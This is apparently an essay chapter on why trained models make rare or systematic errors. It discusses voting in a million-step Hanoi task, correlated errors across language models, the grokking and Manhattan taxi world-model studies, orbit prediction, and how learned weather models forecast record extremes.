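In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided long prompts by making a separate request for every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it.

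For every step, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of all the others. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. If one answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With one error per thousand steps and no voting, we would expect about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per step, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of any error. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more voting.

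Splitting the task up was essential. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when models did many steps in one turn. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-step answer is fully correct about once in 150 attempts, so a vote among a few such answers would rarely include a correct one.

Voting repairs sporadic failures but not systematic ones. If three voters each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them err together with probability

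3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If all three voters share a failure, the vote gets that case wrong every time. If half of each voter's 10% error rate comes from failures that all three share, the vote errs 5.8% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring this below 5%. On a case that each voter gets wrong 60% of the time, a vote of three raises the error rate to 65%.

In the job of 100 sums, taking the majority answer from three carrying adders on each sum would raise the chance of getting them all right from 40% to about 98%. Three fragment adders would all make the same mistakes, so voting would leave the chance at 40%.

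The Hanoi system came close to failing in this way. At one step, gpt-4.1-mini often read the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end, mistook the largest disc for the top one and chose an illegal move. The vote took 18 rounds to settle on the right answer. If the misreading had been a little more common than the correct reading, the vote would have settled on the wrong move, and one wrong move in a million is enough to ruin the solution. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the task. They leave open how many important tasks can be broken into steps this small.

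### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If only one voter has a systematic failure, the others can outvote it, so using different models should help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same errors. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

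Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and answer keys contain mistakes. Whatever the cause, a vote among models can still give the wrong answer when most of them choose the same plausible but wrong option.

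Hägele and colleagues asked each model every question at least 30 times to study how much its errors varied. On science questions and programming tasks, variance accounted for a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning varied more, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The pattern was therefore not only due to harder questions needing more reasoning.

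As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. If this holds more widely, voting often won't fix the few mistakes that a large model still makes on easy questions, while voting and retrying will have more room to help on long, hard tasks. But a model whose answers vary may still never give the right one.

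### What makes the remaining errors cheap?

**A checker that rejects wrong answers.** A good checker takes less work than the task itself and does not fail on the same cases. Casting out nines, an old check on addition, meets both conditions. It reduces each number to a single digit by adding up its digits, repeating if necessary. The sum of those single digits, reduced the same way, should match the reduced answer. In 2,555 + 1,445, the numbers reduce to 8 and 5, which add up to 13, which reduces to 4. The fragment adder's answer, 3,000, reduces to 3, so the check rejects it. A lost carry always changes the digit the answer reduces to, so this check catches every error the fragment adder makes. It misses the carrying adder's slips only when they put a 0 in place of a 9 or a 9 in place of a 0.

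If its first answer is rejected, the carrying adder will almost certainly be right on its second attempt. The fragment adder will give 3,000 on every attempt, so the sum remains unsolved, but the user at least knows it hasn't been solved.

Checks along the way can also prevent the exponential decline. If each step of a 1,000-step task has an independent 1% chance of error and nobody checks the work until the end, getting one perfect run takes about 23,000 attempts on average. With a perfect check after every ten steps, and a return to the last verified point after each failed check, the task takes about 1,106 steps on average, including repeated steps.

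Few checkers are perfect. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and has verified AI proofs of open problems, comes close, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Most work has no such checker, and developers often use a language model instead. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. Models are also poor at checking themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how they reliably fix an error presented as someone else's but miss the same error in their own output. In one test, the one-word prompt "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89%. However, Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their running totals did not fully solve the problem.

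Retrying until an imperfect checker accepts an answer can be dangerous. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and, at random, 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time on a given case, retrying reduces its error rate from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the model always gets the case wrong, retrying always ends in an accepted wrong answer, because the checker eventually passes one.

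Suppose a model can decline a case and hand it to a person. If a wrong answer costs 500 and a handoff costs 10, the model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. This works only if its confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. The fragment adder reports 99% confidence in everything, so it would never decline a sum with a long carry.

The Hanoi system discarded suspect answers, which is a crude way of declining to answer. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers and split votes are signs of confusion, but a model can also be wrong without being confused. The wrong answers at the 18-round step were short and tidy enough to pass the filter.

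Declined steps also add up over a long task. If a model declines 1% of steps at random, it will interrupt 63% of 100-step tasks at least once. An interruption is usually better than an unnoticed error, but someone has to be available to take over.

**Minor or reversible errors.** Sinha and colleagues point out that self-correction is promising where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. That describes a programmer's bad edit to a file with a saved earlier version, but not a nurse's wrong injection. Even a reversible error has to be caught before too much later work depends on it. Minor errors can also add up, because a systematic failure recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up. When the fragment adder wrongly rejects a customer's change, the cashier only has to count it again, but in that shop this would happen at 99 sales out of 100.

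## Does a rare failure show that the model never learned the rule?

It is easy to see why the fragment adder fails on long carries, because its whole method is a table. A trained network's method is harder to see because it is encoded in millions of numbers. If such a network is right 99% of the time, it may have failed on the rest because it never learned the rule, or because it learned the rule and misapplied it. Researchers have found cases of both by examining the inner workings of networks.

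### A rule read from a network's weights

The clearest example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the network design behind most language models) on tables of such operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 13 comes after 12. Each network learned from part of a table and was tested on the rest.

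In their best-known run, the network was trained on half the table for division on the 97-hour clock. It got that half almost entirely right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. They named this late jump grokking. It did not happen for one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, where the networks memorised up to 95% of the table without generalising in the time allowed.

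Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked modular addition. It turns addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the procedure step by step. On a clock with 113 hours, and for a handful of frequencies k, it runs as follows:

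1. Turn a into the angle 2πka/113, stored as a cosine and a sine, and do the same for b.
2. Combine them with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines, to get the angle for a + b.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and add up the scores over all the frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, barely below the right answer. With k = 47 the same answer scores −0.86, so combining a few frequencies puts the right answer clearly ahead. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network's weights and internal activity, and by deleting parts of the calculation to see what failed. The procedure treats all 12,769 sums the same way, so it has no rare cases.

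They also followed the procedure through training. The network first memorises answers, then builds the rotation procedure alongside them, and finally clears the memorised answers away. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers badly hampers the general procedure until that last phase. For a while, the network gets most unseen sums wrong although much of the correct rule is already in its weights. Someone who saw only the test score would conclude that it had just memorised answers.

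Someone who inspects a network's internals can make a similar mistake. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but researchers who analysed them found what looked like a disorderly computation involving every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using a tool suited to addition. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of one suitably chosen number, so multiplying means adding exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent, it shows much the same simple procedure as for addition.

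### Addition by many partial rules

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the individual units, or neurons, that matter when a model answers a sum without writing out any steps. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. For instance, they classed one neuron as a detector of results between 4 and 6, and it most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05.

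For 26 + 37, one such neuron might favour answers in the sixties and another answers that end in 3. Neither can add on its own, but 63 is the only answer that fits both. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

A model of this kind gets a sum wrong when too few of the neurons that respond to it favour the right answer. Unlike the rotation procedure, the heuristics don't guarantee equal accuracy on every sum, and errors should occur where few heuristics apply. With enough overlapping heuristics, though, the gaps could be so small that a user never encounters one. A rare failure in such a model would be a fair sign that it lacks the general rule, but the failure alone could not distinguish the model from a network halfway through grokking.

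### How far can pattern matching reach?

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, asked which unseen cases a learner could get right by pattern matching alone. To answer, they gave the term an exact and rather narrow meaning. Two fragments of input are interchangeable if the training data show them giving the same result in at least k shared contexts, and never different results. Suppose the data contain these three examples:

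- red, 4, A gives 12
- blue, 7, A gives 12
- red, 4, B gives 30

"Red, 4" and "blue, 7" have matched once. A learner that needs only one match can swap them and infer that "blue, 7, B" gives 30 because "red, 4, B" does. The coverage of a training set is every case the learner can reach from it through such swaps.

Chang and colleagues built tasks in which swapping was the only way to generalise. A random table mapped the first two symbols to a hidden value, and a second random table mapped that value and the third symbol to the answer. With 50 symbols, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training continued.

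Within the coverage, accuracy depended on the amount of support. With 5,000 training examples, every test case made of familiar parts already had at least one supporting match. But the networks reached full accuracy only at about 20,000 examples, and the cases with the fewest matches improved last. Too little evidence for the swap can therefore make a case fail even when it comes from the same distribution as the training data and is within the coverage, and this is a plausible source of failures in the tail.

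They also proved that the number of examples needed to master such a task grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of symbols. They measured an exponent of about 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. Networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters gave similar exponents, so in these tasks a larger network did not make up for having fewer examples.

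Tasks are harder still when the second symbol also affects the answer directly, because two fragments are then interchangeable only when they share that symbol. A network needed almost every possible example and 36,000 passes through them to reach 96% on one such task. Even then, it had formed a separate internal representation of each hidden value for each context, rather than one shared across contexts.

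An entry outside the coverage of a random table is an arbitrary fact, like a stranger's birthday. The entries in a modular addition table follow a rule. Adding the same number to two different numbers never gives the same result, so no two numbers are interchangeable, and the coverage is just the training set. A network that fills in the unseen half of the table must therefore be doing something other than pattern matching in this sense. Chang and colleagues mention two candidates, which are using a general property of an operation (for example, that the order of the inputs doesn't matter) and reusing one operation in several places.

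### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The fullest dispute about what a failure proves concerns *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data included no map, but the real street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, determined which turns were possible.

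The first of three training sets contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million trips. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, made to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

By ordinary measures all three networks did very well. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, and between 96% and 99% of their routes for new trips were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

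Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map of its domain. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Testing whether a system distinguishes two positions requires comparing long sequences of moves.

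They therefore tested whether a network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. It should, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there. On this measure, which they call compression, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

They also tested the network with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its turn with a random legal one that left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid.

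| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the first row, replacing 1% of turns would affect only about a third of trips, since routes in that training set average about 40 tokens. Success fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single unplanned turn was usually enough to ruin a trip. Yet after a detour the network only has to get from one intersection to another, which it nearly always does when the problem is posed as a fresh trip. For someone with a map, the two problems are the same. This network was trained on shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, so every position after a detour was out-of-distribution for it.

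The random-walk network did far better, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that its map was incoherent too. They collected its routes for 6,400 trips and drew the streets those routes implied, using a real street wherever one would fit. The drawing included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one. This control rules out an accurate map with errors scattered at random, but not one with errors that cluster in particular situations.

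### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found such clusters inside the random-walk network. They averaged its internal state over many visits to each intersection, which gave every intersection its own direction in the space of possible states. They used these averages to work out where the taxi was on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, they identified the position correctly at least 90% of the time.

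A network can encode information that doesn't affect its output, so they also changed the encoded position. They put the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its intersection, and added the direction for another intersection from which a different turn would lead to the same destination. In a set of 200 trials, the network made the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never made that turn without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when the added and subtracted directions belonged to random intersections.

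The network's state also encoded the streets. A simple readout of that state predicted where each legal move would lead 89% of the time, even at intersections not used to fit the readout.

Finding the way depended on a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but success on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%. An observer who didn't look inside the model might take those failures as evidence of a bad map.

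The network made illegal moves because it confused one intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation between them lies in only 244. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition, and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. The correct intersection usually has by far the strongest signal. If that signal weakens or the noise around it grows, a wrong intersection's signal can become the strongest, and the network then makes a turn that is legal there but may be illegal where the taxi is. Most of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, and the network can often recover its position from the preceding intersections.

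The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the test used to draw the map. The shortest route was typically nine moves long in ordinary rides and 32 in the test. Of the rides that left the streets, 57% did so from one of these states, so a move made there was more than twenty times as likely to be illegal as one made elsewhere. In terms of the earlier bound on distribution shift, the test made these states, where the network did worst, 54 times as common.

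### Repairing the failures

To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's state just before an illegal move. They tried erasing the strongest wrong intersection, clearing the noise from the part of the state that encodes position, and strengthening the signal for the true intersection. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, a wrong but similar intersection was more active than the true one. In these cases, the three edits reduced the probability of an illegal move by 55%, 80% and 56%, respectively. In another quarter, the true intersection was still the most active, but wrong ones influenced the choice of turn. Clearing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 90% in those cases.

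They then strengthened the true position after every move, throughout whole rides. Three times out of four, the hostile detour test in the table replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Test | Unedited | With the position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Hostile detour trips completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

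The edit gives the network the taxi's position, but not which turns are possible there or where they lead. The network must supply that knowledge itself, so the first row is strong evidence that it had the map and that using the map poorly caused about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves. The other rows are less decisive. The network still failed 28% of the detour trips even when it was given the taxi's position at every move. Some failures are also of a different kind. In a larger run without the edit, about 11% of trips ended because the network stopped in the wrong place.

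Beckmann and colleagues also give reasons to distrust the compression score. When they kept pairs of starting routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network's state still gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes in nearly every case. So the score largely reflects how hard the rest of the trip is. The score can also be misleadingly high. A smaller network scored 0.40 after 200 training steps, when only 2% of its rides stayed on the streets.

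### The shortest-path network is a different case

The network that fell from 99% to 8% was the one trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues found that it scored far lower on the same internal measures, but they did not trace its individual failures or try to repair them.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
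| Intersections where changing the encoded position usually changed the move as expected | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| Correct predictions of where a street leads | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with all legal moves correct | 18.1% | 99.4% |
| Typical error of the internal compass | 26° | 18° |

This network had apparently learned a good sense of direction but little of the map. However, it may contain information about position that it makes little use of. A readout trained specifically to find the taxi's position succeeded 92% of the time, against 54% for the averaging method, but edits based on that readout changed the network's moves less often.

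Vafa and colleagues were therefore probably right about the shortest-path network and too pessimistic about the random-walk one. The two networks scored equally on trips without detours, and most of the difference between them seems to come from their training routes. Random walks reach each intersection by many different routes, and Chang and colleagues found that networks need this kind of repeated evidence before they treat two fragments alike.

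A network can also get better at using its map without the map itself improving. Beckmann and colleagues examined a smaller random-walk network trained on six passes through its data instead of one. It scored about the same on most of the internal measures, but it lost track of its position a third as often and completed 78% of the hostile detour trips.

Training a network to predict several moves ahead may help too, because it makes histories with the same future look more alike inside the network, but it can also reinforce invalid steps. Suppose that A leads to C and then E, while B leads to D and then E. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that a simple model trained to look two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs. They added a penalty that ties the predicted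 states to those the network reaches, and report more legal routes and better resistance to disturbances, including on the Manhattan data.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The taxi networks failed at the task they had been trained on, under harder conditions. In a later experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task instead. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it briefly on a second task, predicting the force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

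F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They reasoned that a network that had learned the law would need very few examples.

When given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. After training the network on forces from thousands of other systems, researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

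Part of this test requires information that orbits don't contain. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the masses cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor. The objection therefore weakens conclusions drawn from the strange formulas more than it weakens the overall result.

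In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found only a rough internal map of space. Without accurate positions, it could not reliably compute distances or a force that depends on them.

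They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to keep small errors from building up. When a network was given 100 past positions, its internal state encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, as in Kepler's account of an orbit. When it was given only the last two positions, its internal state encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, which is closer to Newton's account.

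A standard approximation suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r(t) is now its position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration. A network that has the last two positions needs only the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. So the restriction comes close to making the network compute gravity. It works partly because every star in these simulations had the same mass, since otherwise two positions would not determine the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the networks instead of repeating the test of further training. They have given a good explanation of the original failure, but have not shown that their networks would pass the original test.

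The network with the long memory predicted orbits better than the one that represented the force, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone therefore did not favor Newton's law. The Keplerian network had still learned a rule. An ellipse is a correct rule for the path of a single planet, though not a rule about forces, and in Freeborn's example it is what Kepler understood and Brahe did not. So whether a network has learned "the rule" depends on which questions belong to the domain.

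Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in their training text, so they most likely failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

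### What a failure can prove

A failure is evidence that a model lacks a representation only to the extent that a model with the representation would have succeeded. The detour test comes close to meeting this condition for the shortest-path network, because a map makes a trip after a detour no harder than a fresh one. But the random-walk network had a map and sometimes failed the same test, so the conclusion about the shortest-path network also rests on the weak results from examining its internals. The theorems on robust agents do not help, because they let us infer a world model from an agent's success but not what is missing when an agent fails.

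An experimenter can test whether a system has a rule but uses it badly by supplying one missing piece of information and checking whether the failure goes away. Strengthening the network's representation of the taxi's position did this, much as stating in a question that Janelle is a woman does. The added information must not contain the answer, and the system must otherwise stay the same. Liu and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, so their experiment does not meet the second condition. It shows what a transformer can learn about gravity, not what the original network had learned.

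Other failures give little evidence about either. In 6% of the illegal taxi moves that Beckmann and colleagues classified, the network had given all illegal moves a combined probability below one in a thousand, and random sampling happened to pick one. Other rides may have ended early because the network had learned from random walks and wandered until it ran out of moves. A wrong guess about a planet's mass or an entry in a random table is also weak evidence.

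Either kind of failure can put a passenger on the wrong street, but the cause affects how to fix it and when to expect it again. The random-walk network needs help keeping track of its position, and its failures should occur mostly on long trips, while the destination is still far away. The shortest-path network probably needs different training routes, and it can fail after any unexpected turn. Linguists make a similar distinction in people between competence and performance.

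## Do learned weather models fail where physics-based models succeed?

Researchers could check the taxi and orbit networks against a true map or a known law, but only in simplified worlds. Weather allows a similar check on a real problem. Physics-based models solve the equations that describe how air moves, while learned models are networks trained on about forty years of past weather. Researchers can compare both models' forecasts for the same days with the weather that followed to see which was closer.

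### How different are the two kinds of model?

Learned weather models are usually compared with the physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations of atmospheric physics forward in time. A learned model such as Pangu-Weather or GraphCast takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on many standard measures, and they run at least ten thousand times faster.

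Learned weather models do not simply look up past days. An older forecasting method searched the records for a day like today to see what followed. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

However, physics-based models are also partly fitted to data, and learned models depend partly on physics. A physics-based model cannot represent anything smaller than its grid cells, such as a single cloud, so it uses simplified formulas for the combined effect of small processes, and scientists adjust those formulas to fit observations. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), ERA5 combines historical observations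 with an earlier version of ECMWF's own physics-based model. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state produced by a physics-based system.

One remaining difference is that physics-based models use equations of motion that hold for a storm of any strength, while learned models rely on examples that may not include the strongest storms.

### Storms left out of the training data

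Weather scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but does not appear in the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by leaving strong storms out of the training data for FourCastNet, a learned weather model. In an article about the experiment, they connect it to philosophical questions about whether AI can learn and understand.

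Lower air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone means a stronger storm. The team removed from the 1979–2015 training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, which they treated as Category 5.

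All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, and the three just described also did about equally well on weak cyclones. On the strongest storms, the two versions trained with strong storms did fairly well, though their forecasts were somewhat too weak, while the version trained without strong storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5, while every forecast from the third kept the storm's pressure above 980 hectopascals. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in the third version's training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken.

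These errors are dangerous because the model forecasts a moderate storm with no sign that anything is wrong. They are also systematic, like the fragment adder's.

Its training data still included many storms with equally low pressure outside the tropics, but these did not help. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

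Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. When the team removed strong storms from the training data only for the western Pacific, or only for the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of its forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. The model evidently learned something about strong cyclones in one ocean that applied in another, but it could not learn this from weak cyclones.

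The model trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the test storms about as well as the full version did. Large-scale winds mostly determine a storm's path, and those winds are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

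### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in real records. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it fell outside the range of the 1979–2017 data in the relevant direction for the same place and calendar month. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

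One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. Its advantage was largest for forecasts up to a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records, and they made record heat too cool and record cold too warm.

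The three learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute the cap to the models interpolating between past weather patterns, whereas the physics-based model, HRES, can use physical principles to forecast beyond them. The learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, as different language models do.

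### The trouble with judging only extreme days

In October 2026, two groups objected that much of this pattern comes from how Zhang and colleagues made the comparison (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*; Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*).

Their objection starts from what a single-number forecast means. Suppose tomorrow will be either 30°C or 40°C, with equal probability. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. A forecast of 35 has a squared error of 25 either way. Training a model to reduce squared error therefore pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average can never happen. HRES is one run of the equations, so it describes one way the weather could go rather than an average.

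To see how much this matters on extreme days, suppose a town has 100 summer days, of which 90 reach 30°C and 10 reach 40°C. A physics-based run forecasts 40°C on ten days and is right on six of them. It forecasts 30°C on the other 90, but four of those reach 40°C. A learned model has the same information but forecasts the average outcome, so it forecasts 36°C on the ten days when the physics-based run forecasts 40°C, and about 30.4°C on the rest. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

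| Forecast | All 100 days | The 10 hot days |
|---|---|---|
| Single physics-based run | 2.8°C | 6.3°C |
| Average | 2.5°C | 6.8°C |

The learned model does better overall but worse on hot days, and it never forecasts above 36, as if it were capped. But the two forecasts contain the same information, because anyone who knew these figures could convert one into the other. Both imply a 60% chance of a hot day on each of ten days and a 4% chance on each of the others.

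Even a perfect forecast of the average temperature will be too low on days selected because they turned out hot, and the gap grows as the selection becomes stricter. Suppose the possible temperatures for a certain kind of day follow a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, so the forecast is always 38°C. Days of this kind that exceed 40°C are on average 3.1°C hotter than the forecast. Those that exceed 42°C are 4.7°C hotter, and those that exceed 44°C are 6.6°C hotter. The gap grows in close to the straight line that Zhang and colleagues found, even though this example assumes no limit on how far the forecaster can extrapolate.

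Scoring forecasts only on record days rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicts a record every day will never miss one. Statisticians call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and made further checks. In one, they looked only at cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. In another, they raised and lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and compared the records it caught with its false alarms. HRES did better again. In the example of the town, both forecasts would do equally well on the second check, because they single out the same ten days. Averaging alone therefore does not obviously explain all of HRES's lead.

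Part of the explanation may be the choice of dataset used as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same data. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset.

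Biegert and colleagues had already tried to compare the same models fairly in June 2026. They used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities, then scored those probabilities over all days. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking weather. Because they fitted the method to the same year they scored it on, the result measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a forecaster could have used it at the time.

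### Comparing probabilities

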